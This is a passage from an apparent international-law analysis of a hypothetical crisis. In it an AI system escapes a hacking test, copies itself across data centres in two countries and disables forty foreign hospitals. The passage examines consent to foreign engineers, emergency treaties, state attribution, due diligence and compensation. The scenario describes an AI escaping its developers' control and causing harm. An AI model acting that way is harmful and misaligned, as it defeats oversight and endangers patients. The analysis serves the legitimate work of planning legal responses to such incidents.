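In the invented emergency, the test gives different answers depending on who applies it. The company in A knows that AI is the cause and that it has lost control, so it reaches "escalate" at the third criterion before the first hospital fails. B knows neither fact, so it has to notice that forty outages share a cause, judge the harm severe and find that the copies are spread over two countries. It might reach "escalate" on day 3 or 4. If A's officials conceal the source, B has only this slower route. Even a developer acting in good faith may be late, as OpenAI was in July 2026. An "escalate" result has no legal force until states agree to attach a duty to it.

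### Acting on suspicion

The legal scholar Jon Truby has proposed starting emergency measures once officials suspect AI is involved, without waiting for proof. This would change the first of the eight criteria most. The ricin case was excluded because nobody had confirmed a role for AI, and B's outage could be excluded for the same reason in its first days, when it would look much like ordinary ransomware or a failed software update.

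The health regulations offer some support for warning early, since a state must report an unexplained cluster of illness long before it has identified the germ. Reaching certainty about AI would probably take longer. Hugging Face also went public before it knew the source. An early warning that turns out to be wrong does little harm, since hospitals would only have to check their networks, and cloud companies in A and C would only have to search the servers they rent out for one customer's programs.

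The main objection to a low threshold is that so much software now contains AI that almost any serious computer failure could raise a suspicion of it. Contact point staff who received such alerts every day would soon ignore them, so officials would need some minimum evidence before sending one, such as signs of an intruder working faster than any human hacker could. A low threshold is also much easier to justify for some measures than for others. On a reasonable suspicion, B could ask A and C to preserve their server logs and name a technical contact who answers at night. Disabling A's servers would need far firmer evidence, because it could cut off emergency telephone lines in A when the cause might turn out to be a faulty update.

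## Foreign help with the country's consent

If A's government invited B's engineers to disable the copies, their work would be lawful, although the same work without an invitation would violate A's sovereignty. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, valid consent excuses almost any act that stays within its limits. The main exception is the breach of a peremptory norm. With A's consent, B's officials could search a data centre in A, copy its logs or cut its power.

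Consent affects only the legal relations between the state that gives it and the state that receives it. A's invitation would not cover the servers in C, so B would also need an invitation from C's government.

### What makes consent valid

According to the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 20, a state must give its consent freely and actually express it. If B cannot reach A, it cannot presume that A would have agreed. Coercion, corruption, fraud or error can make consent invalid. If B promised only to disconnect servers but sent its team to copy the model, A could treat its consent as invalid.

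The person who consents must also have the authority to do so. A head of government or foreign minister can normally consent for the state, but it is less clear whether a junior official can. In 1910 Vinayak Savarkar, an Indian prisoner of the British, escaped from a ship at Marseille, and a French gendarme caught him and helped British officers take him back on board. In 1911 an arbitral tribunal decided that Britain did not have to return him to France, and the Commission's commentary treats the gendarme's help as France's implied consent. Even so, B would be unwise to treat a password from a technician at A's telecoms regulator as A's consent.

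The company that lost control of the system cannot consent on A's behalf. It may hire a private security firm from B, but B's officials need permission from A's government before they search or seize anything in A. B would also have to confirm that an invitation was genuine, since a system that can break into forty hospitals might be able to forge an email from a ministry.

A can limit its consent to particular buildings, methods or dates. It might allow B's team to disconnect listed servers on condition that the emergency telephone lines stay up. If the team then disabled a different building, A's consent would not excuse that act. A could still give up its claim afterwards, but B could not count on this when it acted.

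### Military help by invitation

Many governments keep their best network specialists in the armed forces, and A may invite foreign soldiers as well as civilians. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice accepted that a government, but not its opposition, can ask another state to intervene.

The Court examined the limits of such an invitation in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005). Congo's government had allowed Ugandan troops into the east of the country to fight rebels who were attacking Uganda. The Court found that this consent covered only certain places and aims, and that Congo could withdraw it without any particular formality, as it had done by 8 August 1998 at the latest. Uganda's troops stayed and took more territory. The Court found this to be an unlawful use of force, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay 325 million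 dollars.

If A told B's military team to leave on day 7, while half of the copies were still running, the team would have to stop work unless B had another legal ground for staying. A treaty can make withdrawal more orderly by requiring notice and a handover.

### The Assistance Convention

After Chernobyl, states agreed on standard terms for invited help (*1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, Centre for International Law). The treaty covers only nuclear accidents and radiological emergencies, but its terms are detailed enough to examine how they would work for an incident at a data centre.

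Any party to the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* that needs help may ask for it, whether or not the emergency began on its territory. Under an AI version, A could ask for engineers to remove the copies, and B could ask for help restoring its hospitals. The requesting state specifies what it needs, and a state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms. It has no duty to help, according to the IAEA's summary of the treaty. Parties also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend, and each keeps a contact point available at all hours that can make requests and accept offers. These rules would carry over to AI almost unchanged, and the contact points would help B check that an invitation was genuine.

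The requesting state has overall command on its territory, while the helpers' leader keeps immediate supervision of their team and equipment, in cooperation with the local authorities. In A's data centre, this would let A's officials decide which servers to disconnect and B's team leader decide how to do it. It would work less well if A's officials lacked the skills to assess the steps they were approving. The clause also refers to command within the requesting state's territory, so it does not clearly cover engineers who log in from B. An AI treaty would have to give A the same authority over remote work.

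Helpers may work for free or ask for reimbursement. When deciding whether to charge, they must consider where the accident originated, among other things. B could therefore reasonably charge A for removing a system that came from A and had disabled B's hospitals, although haggling over the bill on day 5 would take time.

### Clauses that would fail in a data centre

Both sides must protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed assistance. These duties may be enough to protect the layout of a damaged reactor, but A's secrets would be easier to steal and more valuable to a competitor. An engineer could copy a model's weights onto a few portable drives, and A might never find out. Engineers who had read the company's source code would also still know what they had learned from it after they went home.

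The Convention's immunities make this problem worse. A state that accepts foreign helpers must protect them from arrest and legal process for acts in the performance of their duties, and it may not seize their equipment. At a nuclear accident, the equipment might be radiation meters, but in a data centre it would include laptops. A could not lawfully confiscate a laptop that it suspected of holding a copy of the model. A could argue that stealing a model was not part of the engineers' duties, but it would need to examine the laptop to prove the theft. An AI agreement should therefore require helpers to work on machines that the requesting state supplies and keeps. That state could also vet the team, since the immunities cover only people it has accepted.

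The requesting state also bears most of the legal risk. It cannot sue the helpers for death, injury or damage they cause on its territory, and it must handle claims that others bring against them. It must also compensate the helping state for injured staff and lost equipment. These rules do not apply to wilful misconduct by the individuals responsible. If B's team accidentally cut A's emergency lines, A would have to handle claims from people who could not call an ambulance. Few governments would send engineers without such protection. But the clause does not cover damage outside the requesting state's territory, and a mistake in A's data centre could destroy records in a fourth country within seconds.

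Parties may opt out of the clauses on immunities and claims, and many have. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* lists the United States, China and Russia among the parties. France, India and Canada have rejected the main provisions on both subjects. China accepts the claims clause except in cases of gross negligence and has opted out of binding dispute settlement. Governments that will not promise immunity to foreign radiation experts would probably be even more reluctant to promise it to foreign engineers near their most advanced models.

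### Whether a state must accept help

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) is the fullest attempt to answer this question. The Commission presents the articles as a mixture of existing law and proposals for new law, and they are not binding as a treaty.

Article 11 gives a state a duty to seek outside help to the extent that a disaster "manifestly exceeds its national response capacity". A state may be able to manage one part of the response but need help with another. The state judges its own capacity, but must do so in good faith, and it may choose whom to ask. Under Article 12, other states may offer help, and an offer does not count as interference. They have no duty to help, but they must quickly consider and answer a specific request.

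Article 13 requires the consent of the state where the disaster takes place, but adds that "consent to external assistance shall not be withheld arbitrarily". That state must also announce its decision in good time whenever possible. According to the Commission's commentary, a refusal is not arbitrary in three situations:

- The state is able and willing to respond adequately with its own resources.
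- It has already accepted sufficient help from someone else.
- The offer does not comply with the articles, for instance because the help would not be neutral and impartial.

The commentary treats refusing a proper offer as very likely to be arbitrary if no other help is available. Refusing without giving reasons can also support that conclusion, and a long silence can count as a refusal.

Under this test, A could decline help in the first variant, where it is coping. In the second, where A lacks the skills, it could turn B's engineers away only if it had enough help from elsewhere, perhaps from an ally. In the third, where A conceals the source, ignoring an offer of help from B would be the hardest to defend. But even if A refused arbitrarily, B's engineers could not lawfully enter A, because Article 13 still requires A's consent.

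The articles apply only if the emergency is a disaster, which they define as a calamitous event or series of events that seriously disrupts the functioning of society by causing many deaths, severe suffering, the displacement of large numbers of people, or extensive damage to property or the environment. The event may be human-made. The failure of forty hospitals would probably qualify because of the suffering of patients, at least if B were a small country or other hospitals could not take them in. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 would fall far short of this definition.

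The harder problem for B is that B itself is most naturally the "affected State" in the invented emergency. The articles use that term for the state in whose territory, or in territory under whose jurisdiction or control, a disaster occurs. The duties to seek help and not to refuse it arbitrarily exist mainly to protect people in the territory of the state that has them. A could say that its own population was safe, and that the articles therefore did not require it to let anyone in.

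B could reply that the event began in A and only its effects were felt in B. The commentary gives this some support, since it describes a disaster as both an event and its effects and allows for different states being "affected" in different scenarios. But this is a weak basis for requiring A to admit foreign engineers for the benefit of people abroad. B would do better to rely on due diligence and argue that a state fails to take reasonable steps if it cannot stop serious harm to its neighbours and rejects competent help.

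### Myanmar after Cyclone Nargis

Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar on 2 May 2008 and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The military government accepted some foreign supplies but delayed visas for relief workers and restricted their access to the Irrawaddy Delta, the worst-hit area. American, British and French naval ships waited offshore with aid that the government would not let them deliver directly. France's foreign minister suggested relying on the responsibility to protect, a doctrine about mass atrocities, but other governments did not adopt his suggestion.

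The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, met Myanmar's leader, Than Shwe, on 23 May and obtained a promise to admit relief workers of all nationalities. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Myanmar belongs, then coordinated the aid together with the government and the UN. The American ships left in early June with their cargo still on board.

The Commission had begun work on disasters only the year before and finished its articles in 2016. Under its later test, the early restrictions look arbitrary. The disaster clearly exceeded Myanmar's capacity, and the government had not found enough help elsewhere. The government might have objected that warships were not neutral, but that would not explain the visa delays for civilian doctors.

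Even in such a strong case, no state forced its way in. Help reached the delta because the government agreed to it, partly through neighbours it trusted more than it trusted Western navies. A might likewise accept engineers from a regional organisation or a neutral state, even if it would never accept them from B. But Myanmar's agreement took three weeks, and B's patients could not wait that long. Myanmar's refusal also hurt people in Myanmar, which made the legal criticism simple, whereas B would be complaining about harm to its own patients.

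### The negotiations on a disaster treaty

The UN General Assembly decided in December 2024 to turn the Commission's work into a binding treaty by the end of 2027. Governments had until 31 December 2025 to propose amendments, according to the United Nations' history of the negotiations. A conference will meet in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if necessary. The Assembly's legal committee discussed the conference again on 13 and 14 October 2026, according to the United Nations' page on the committee.

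The rule against arbitrary refusal may be dropped. China's *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* would delete it and replace the duty to seek help with a statement that a state "may" do so. China argues that "arbitrarily" is vague and open to abuse, and that the rule lacks support in treaties and state practice. It also says that the commentary does not explain how to identify an arbitrary refusal. That is an exaggeration, because the commentary gives three examples, but the articles do not specify who would decide a disputed case. China cites similar doubts from states as different as Britain, Iran and Argentina.

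Brazil's *Protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2025) proposes dropping both the duty to seek help and the ban on refusing it arbitrarily. A state that refused help would instead have to give "due consideration" to its duty to protect people. Brazil fears that a duty to seek help would encourage other states to claim a right to provide it. Switzerland's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* would extend the ban to cover consent that a state "withdrew" arbitrarily. A government would then need a good reason to expel foreign engineers halfway through their work.

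The American position is less clear. In comments on the Commission's 2016 session, the United States preferred guidelines to a treaty and regarded some of the articles as proposals for new law. In late 2025 it told the Assembly that it would give disaster aid when that "aligns with our national interest". The United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* lists American proposals among the submissions that arrived after the preparatory meeting of August and September 2026.

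China's objection matters especially for AI because some of the most advanced systems are Chinese. Because China openly rejects the duty to accept help, B would struggle to argue that customary law already imposes it. A may also stay out of the treaty.

### Access to the model

Helpers can do some tasks without the model. They need network plans and administrator passwords to switch off machines. Cloud companies could look for more copies by checking files against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights that nobody can use to rebuild the model. This would find exact copies but miss any that the system had altered. Engineers would need to run the model to predict what the system will do next or to test a countermeasure, and they might want its weights and source code. They might also need to inspect the company's security systems to check that no copy had survived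 there.

A government may regard all of this as a national secret. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, write that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. They are discussing routine checks under a treaty, and a government might allow more access in an emergency. But A would then have to decide within hours whether to grant access it had refused for years, knowing that some helpers might spy.

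A could reduce the risk by having its own staff handle the model while foreign engineers watched and advised. It could also share the hash, the stolen passwords and a description of the attacks without letting anyone into the building. If copies were already running in C, C's police could seize the servers, so part of the secret would already be outside A's control.

Foreign technology can also help without anyone sharing secrets. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, describes how Hugging Face used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, to investigate the intrusion of July 2026. Hugging Face had first tried other companies' leading models through their online services. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked these requests because they looked like attempts to carry out an attack. GLM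 5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it on their own machines.

No government had to consent, because an American company was running publicly available software on its own systems. B's hospitals could do the same without asking A or China. Sherman concludes that a US ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of this defence, but accepts that such models can contain hidden weaknesses. However, the American models failed because of their safeguards, so their developers could solve the problem by giving vetted investigators wider access. A downloaded model also cannot switch off a server in another country, so B would still need A's cooperation to stop the attack at its source.

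### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding AI agreements close to impossible until a crisis makes inaction more damaging. They therefore recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks and separate modules in advance, so that governments could adopt them quickly in a crisis. They also want diplomatic back-channels, tested methods for shutting models down, and AI safety institutes with a formal role in emergencies.

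Nuclear law offers a precedent. Before Chernobyl, the IAEA had published model terms for emergency assistance that two states could adopt by special agreement at the time of an accident. This earlier work, which the preamble to the Assistance Convention mentions, may help explain how states could adopt the treaty only five months after Chernobyl. To that extent the Chatham House proposal is sound, but it is mainly meant to produce lasting rules after a crisis, and A and B would need a text they could sign on day 5. This could be a short text naming who may invite a team, which machines the team may touch, whose laptops it uses, who pays for mistakes and when it must leave. Even with a draft ready, both sides would still have to want a deal.

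Governments already give one another this kind of help against cyberattacks. Costa Rica accepted help from the United States, Spain and Israel in 2022 after ransomware attacks, one of which disrupted its public health service. The same year, a team from US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, went to Albania at the government's invitation to search state networks after Iranian cyberattacks. The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created a reserve of vetted private companies that member states and some partner countries can call on after a serious incident.

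These schemes would suit B, which could invite foreign teams into its hospitals without revealing much of strategic value. They suit A less well. The helpers have mostly been allies or friendly states searching the host's networks for an outside attacker, whereas engineers in A would be examining the host's own technology. The United States and China have no comparable scheme. Their incident channel, as far as the two governments have described it, is for passing on warnings. A would also have to admit that it has a problem, and officials who are denying that the system came from their country are unlikely to ask foreign engineers to remove it.

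## When the country of origin is itself in breach

If A refuses help or accepts it too late, B will want to know whether A has broken international law, because B could take countermeasures only in response to a breach. A breach would also make B's claim to compensation far stronger. B could argue that the AI system's conduct counts as A's own, which would make A responsible for the attacks on the hospitals as if its officials had carried them out. Or B could accept that the system belonged to a private company and argue that A failed to stop the system from harming other states.

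### When the system's conduct counts as the state's

Four of the Articles on State Responsibility matter for the first argument, and the result depends on who was running the system.

| A state answers for conduct if | Private laboratory | State contractor | Military system |
|---|---|---|---|
| a state organ carried it out (Article 4) | No | No, unless the company depends completely on the state | Yes |
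| a body with public powers carried it out while using them (Article 5) | No | Only if A's law gave the company such powers | Not needed |
| the state instructed, directed or controlled it (Article 8) | Only if officials directed the operation | Possible, but hard to prove | Not needed |
| the state later acknowledged and adopted it as its own (Article 11) | Possible | Possible | Not needed |

The company in the invented emergency is private, and a licence, a safety inspection or a government shareholding would not make it a state organ. B might rely on Article 8, since governments fund and advise many AI developers, but the International Court of Justice set a high standard in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the Court did not attribute their abuses to it because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective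 control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

A test based on control is hard to apply to a system that nobody controls. If A's officials had told the company to run the hacking test from which the system escaped, B could argue instead that the attack followed from their instructions. The International Law Commission's commentary makes this argument difficult. Under the commentary, a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. Attribution depends on whether the conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it, and shutting down foreign hospitals would very probably go beyond the hacking test.

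Article 5 is more useful when a contractor holds public powers. The commentary's examples include private firms that guard prisons. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for such a contractor's conduct even when the contractor exceeds its authority. If A's law had empowered the company to search private networks for intruders, and its system attacked B's hospitals during a search, A might be responsible for the attack. Article 5 would not cover a company that merely sold software to a ministry.

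If A's armed forces had deployed the system, B's case would be much stronger, because the armed forces are a state organ and Article 7 covers them too. Scholars disagree about whether a state is responsible for machines that act without a human decision. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that some writers refuse to attribute a fully autonomous machine's conduct to a state unless the state has direct and effective control over it. Pacholska thinks today's autonomous weapons raise no special problem, since a commander authorises their use and the state is responsible for the commander's conduct. Pacholska proposes treating future weapons that can change their own rules of operation much like state organs.

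This seems the better view, because otherwise a state could reduce its responsibility by giving its weapons more autonomy. But the view concerns weapons a state has put into use, and a military research system might escape before any commander decided to use it. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that a state can also be responsible at the development stage, if it fails to ensure that its systems are designed to comply with its obligations.

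A could also become responsible for the attack by adopting it as its own afterwards. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, endorsed the occupation and decided that it should continue. The Court held in 1980 that this turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. A would do something similar if it discovered copies of the system in B's ministries and ordered the company to leave them running so that A could read the ministries' files. Merely admitting that the system came from A would not be enough, so A could warn other states without becoming responsible for the attack by doing so.

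### The cases on preventing harm abroad

B's first argument would probably fail on the facts of the invented emergency. The second has a longer history. A privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It awarded damages against Canada and set limits on the smelter's emissions. But Canada had agreed by treaty to let the tribunal do both, so *Trail Smelter* is weaker evidence of a general duty than its fame suggests.

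In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held Albania responsible for the deaths of 44 British sailors without establishing who had laid the mines that killed them. Albania had watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had warned nobody. The Court would not presume knowledge just because the mines lay in Albanian waters, but it let Britain rely on inferences from circumstantial evidence because a victim state usually cannot collect evidence on another state's territory. B would need to rely on the same kind of inference to prove what A's ministries knew.

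In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river the countries share. The Court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators. A state must also assess an industrial project's environmental impact in advance if the project risks significant harm across a border. Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the joint river commission before authorising the mills. But Argentina lost the main part of its case because it could not prove that the one mill in operation had caused harmful pollution or that Uruguay had been careless.

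The Court returned to the subject in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. Ridings (2025) summarises the opinion in *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to European governments' legal advisers. A state commits a wrongful act if it does not exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, for example if it fails to regulate private actors' emissions. The law firm Hausfeld writes in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* that a state's failure to regulate private conduct can be attributed to it even though the conduct itself is not. If the same reasoning applied to AI, B would not have to prove that A had directed the company. However, advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one is about the climate.

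### What B would have to prove

B's case against A would rest on four premises:

1. A knew of the danger, or should have known.
2. The danger was one of significant harm to another state.
3. A had the means to prevent or reduce the harm.
4. A failed to take the steps that a reasonable state would have taken with those means.

If all four are true and the harm has occurred, A has breached its duty. The list combines two overlapping duties that Coco and Dias (2024) keep separate in *'Handle with Care'*. The *Corfu Channel* duty concerns acts contrary to other states' rights and requires knowledge of those acts. The no-harm rule, which comes from *Trail Smelter*, also covers harm from lawful activities, but the harm must be significant. B would probably plead both.

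State A could object that only the company knew. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that the UN's voluntary norm on cyber operations applies to a state that is aware of such an operation or has received notice of it in good faith, and that it does not require states to monitor everything on their networks. But a government cannot protect itself by staying ignorant. Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, points out in a 2026 speech, *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, that due diligence has long included the vigilance expected of good government, and that greater technical capability raises the standard for what a state should know.

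How much A must have known to be in breach depends on what B says A should have done. After the incidents of July and August 2026, no government with an advanced AI developer on its territory can plausibly say that an escape from a test was unforeseeable. Under the no-harm rule, knowledge of that general risk may be enough to require safety rules. But A could not have ordered a shutdown until it knew that this system had escaped, and knowledge of the general risk doesn't show that it knew this.

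According to the Commission's commentary on its prevention articles, "significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property. Disabling forty hospitals easily meets this standard. A could better object that the articles cover only physical consequences, which seems to exclude damage caused by software.

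Coco and Dias reply that the underlying customary duty is wider. It developed partly in disputes about weapons, foreigners and hostile propaganda, before governments worried much about the environment. They cite lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people as examples of non-physical harm. Their support is thin. The lost revenue example, for instance, relies on one judge's separate opinion. B may not need this argument, because patients who miss treatment suffer physically. If the system had only copied confidential files, as in the Australian Medicare incident, B's claim under the no-harm rule would depend much more on this disputed argument.

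**Capacity.** A might say that it lacked the engineers, or that its law did not allow it to order the company to stop. The first excuse is much stronger than the second. Coco and Dias write that a state must act reasonably according to its own capacity, but must also acquire the minimum government apparatus it needs to do so. The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 concerned Britain's failure to stop a private shipyard from supplying a warship to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The tribunal rejected gaps in British law as an excuse and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other ships. A government that has left itself without any power over AI developers could have the same excuse rejected.

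**Reasonable steps.** A will object that B is judging it with hindsight and, correctly, that the duty never guaranteed success. But under the Commission's commentary, the required care rises with the harm at stake, and the Court called the standard in the climate opinion "stringent". Ridings notes that the Court did not explain what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one. B would therefore do best to name specific steps that A did not take, such as cutting the copies' network access, asking C to search its data centres or telling B which software flaw the system was using.

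### Whether the duty binds states at all

A could reject the whole argument by denying that international law imposes a general duty of due diligence. On this view, a state must be diligent only where a particular rule requires it, such as the rule against polluting a neighbour's environment, and no such rule exists for AI. The question is open even within the International Law Commission, which made due diligence a separate topic in 2025 and appointed Ridings to lead the work. The LCIL International Law Centre Podcast describes a lecture in which Ridings planned to ask whether the climate opinion could support a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had confined due diligence to a standard attached to other rules.

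Oyarzábal suggests treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, the duty to prevent environmental damage as its application in one field, and due diligence as the standard for judging compliance. The no-harm rule could then also be applied to AI, but Oyarzábal warns against transferring environmental rules to other fields without checking that they fit. An earlier study group of the International Law Association, a scholarly body, ended because it lacked a workable method of comparing the fields.

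Governments openly disagree about whether due diligence is a binding obligation in cyberspace. France, Finland and the Netherlands have described it as one. One of the national positions collected in the Cyber Policy Portal includes a duty to take preventive measures when a state knows that people under its jurisdiction intend a harmful operation. The United States, Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said that they see no binding rule, or none yet. Digital Watch reports that at the end of a five-year round of UN talks, the EU, Canada, Switzerland and others complained that the draft text did not adequately reflect the discussions of due diligence.

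These objections would matter a great deal if A were the United States, where several leading AI companies are based. Coco and de Souza Dias's *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* argues that even without a special rule for cyberspace, a patchwork of existing duties already applies, whatever the technology. That is persuasive for injuries to patients, since it would be odd if a state had to stop a factory from poisoning people abroad but could ignore a program that injured patients there. It is less persuasive for minor damage to data. Customary law also depends on what states accept, and an analogy will not easily establish the duty against a government that has consistently denied it in public.

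The UN norm has another gap, because it covers only the use of a state's territory for "internationally wrongful acts", which only states and other subjects of international law can commit. If no state directed the system in A, its attack on the hospitals was arguably not such an act. The norm's drafters were thinking of governments and hackers. The no-harm rule fits better because it can apply to harm that involves no prior wrongful act, such as damage from a smelter's fumes.

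### The case for a duty to regulate dangerous AI

Most of A's opportunities to prevent the emergency came before day 1, when it could have required secure testing, emergency shutdown procedures and early reports. Several scholars argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. In a chapter written in 2021, Coco and Dias derive this obligation from the general duties of prevention, human rights law and the law of armed conflict. They list impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation among the measures a state may have to take. They argue that a state should be taken to know that AI can fail in situations it was not trained for, because researchers have documented this risk.

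This argument may be too broad. Almost every AI system can fail in unfamiliar conditions, so under it a state would count as knowing about nearly every accident in advance. The argument is stronger when limited to systems that have shown they can break into other people's computers, as some did in 2026. A government would then have evidence of a specific danger and a manageable number of companies to supervise.

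Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life in human rights law obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They say that experts disagree about the probability that AI will destroy humanity, but generally accept that it is above zero. They then rely on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, to argue that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible.

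The second step is the most open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle is still disputed. In *Pulp Mills* the Court accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but did not relieve Argentina of the burden of proof. The climate opinion gives them more support, because it includes precaution among the factors for judging diligence. That makes precaution relevant to applying an existing duty, but does not create a separate duty to regulate a new technology.

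The third step may not cover B's patients, because human rights treaties mainly protect people under a state's jurisdiction, and these patients are not under A's. Oyarzábal observes that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate companies to prevent violations abroad, although some governments, including that of the United States, resist extending their obligations in this way. The argument was also designed for the risk of extinction, so B could apply it to the case of forty hospitals only by showing that the precautionary principle also covers much smaller harms.

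*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology leaders' warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Such warnings would also help B prove that A knew of the danger, because A could hardly call it unforeseeable after the heads of its own companies had described it. An article in the online journal Just Security says only that present law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and used on their territory.

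Even if the duty exists, its content is uncertain. In the climate opinion, the Court could draw on treaties, an agreed temperature goal and decades of scientific assessments. A judge in B's case would have no comparable international standard for how securely a company must test a model. The judge could look at the EU's AI Act, California's law and the companies' own safety policies, but A could reply that it never agreed to follow them. B would therefore have a much better case against a government with no rules than against one with rules that turned out to be too weak.

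### The four premises in the invented emergency

If A is coping, with its engineers at work and its officials keeping B informed, B will struggle to prove the fourth premise. The weak point in A's position is the ten-day schedule, because B could argue that A should cut the power to the data centres immediately and accept the loss of its own emergency telephone lines. Due diligence probably does not require a state to endanger its own people if there is a safer method. But A would have to look for one, such as moving emergency calls to another network so that it could cut the power sooner. A could not defend the ten-day schedule if it had chosen it to protect the company's paying customers.

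If A is willing but overwhelmed, it may not have breached any obligation. In *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda*, Uganda complained that Congo, then called Zaire, had tolerated rebels who attacked Uganda from Zaire's eastern border region. The Court found that neither government had been able to stop the rebels in such remote, mountainous terrain, and that Zaire's failure to act did not amount to toleration. A could likewise say that it knew about the copies, did everything it could and failed. If so, B's patients would be no safer, but B could not lawfully take countermeasures and would have to rely on necessity instead.

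That defence covers only what A could not do. If A had no legal power over the company, the *Alabama* award would count against A. Turning away competent foreign engineers would also weaken its defence. B could ask whether, before the accident, A had ever required the company to prepare for a loss of control. A poor country that hosted one data centre would have a much better answer than a rich one that had promoted its AI industry and resisted safety rules.

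B's case is strongest if A's officials conceal the source. Their silence is A's own conduct, and it shows that they knew. B could rely on the failure to warn even if A could not stop the copies. The practical difficulty is proving what the officials knew. B might have to infer it from their decision to disconnect their own ministries before the attack spread, much as the Court inferred Albania's knowledge from its watch over the strait.

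The same premises apply to C, which at first knows nothing about the copies on its territory. Once B has sent C's government the addresses of the servers, C can order the hosting companies to disconnect them. If C then does nothing for days, it may be in breach even though A, where the system came from, is not.

### Who pays for the damage

To win compensation from A under general international law, B must prove both a breach and that the breach caused the damage. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded no compensation because nobody could show that Serbia's efforts would have averted the killings. B would face the same problem if it complained about lax regulation, since the system might also have escaped from a well-regulated laboratory. Concealment is easier to link to the damage, because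 if A had warned B on day 1, B could have disconnected hospitals that failed on day 3.

Lawyers often call such a system fault-based, although the Articles do not make fault a general condition of responsibility. Ridings asks whether due diligence is reintroducing fault indirectly. In practice, B has to show that A was at least careless. If A was careful, B's patients and hospitals bear the loss unless they can recover it from the company.

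Under the Liability Convention of 1972, by contrast, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the surface of the Earth, so the victim need not prove carelessness. On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a large area. Canadian and American teams searched for months. The operation cost Canada nearly 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed about 6.04 million of this from the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million without admitting liability.

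Canada did not have to show how the satellite had failed or what Soviet engineers could have done about it, but it still took three years of diplomacy to recover about half of its claim and less than a quarter of its costs. The two governments also disagreed about whether the Convention covered the claim. The Convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, and Canada argued that radioactive debris lying on its land was damage to property. An AI treaty that copied this definition would cover B's injured patients, but states would have the same kind of argument about hospitals whose computers were intact but unusable.

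An AI system would also be harder than a satellite to attribute to a state. Governments track satellites and can usually tell who launched one. But one company might train a model in one country, and another might modify it in a second and run it in a third. B would need to know where the system came from before it could claim compensation, and a government that was strictly liable would have another reason to hide the system's origin.

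Coco and Dias's reading of existing law would partly close the gap. They argue that a state breaches the no-harm rule only when harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim, so even a careful A would have to pay. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's prevention articles, which require only best efforts, or with the climate opinion, which treats the lack of diligence as the breach. B could raise the argument in negotiations, but a court is unlikely to accept it.

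A new agreement could make the industry pay instead. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines compensation for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage, and identifies strict liability and funds that pool risk as models for AI. A fund could pay B's hospitals before anyone had decided whether A was at fault. But rivalry over AI is likely to obstruct such a scheme, according to the paper, since the countries with the largest developers would have to agree to contribute. Similarly, treaties on compensation for nuclear accidents existed before Chernobyl in 1986, but the Soviet Union had not joined them, and no state brought a formal claim against it over the disaster.

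## Pressure and countermeasures short of force

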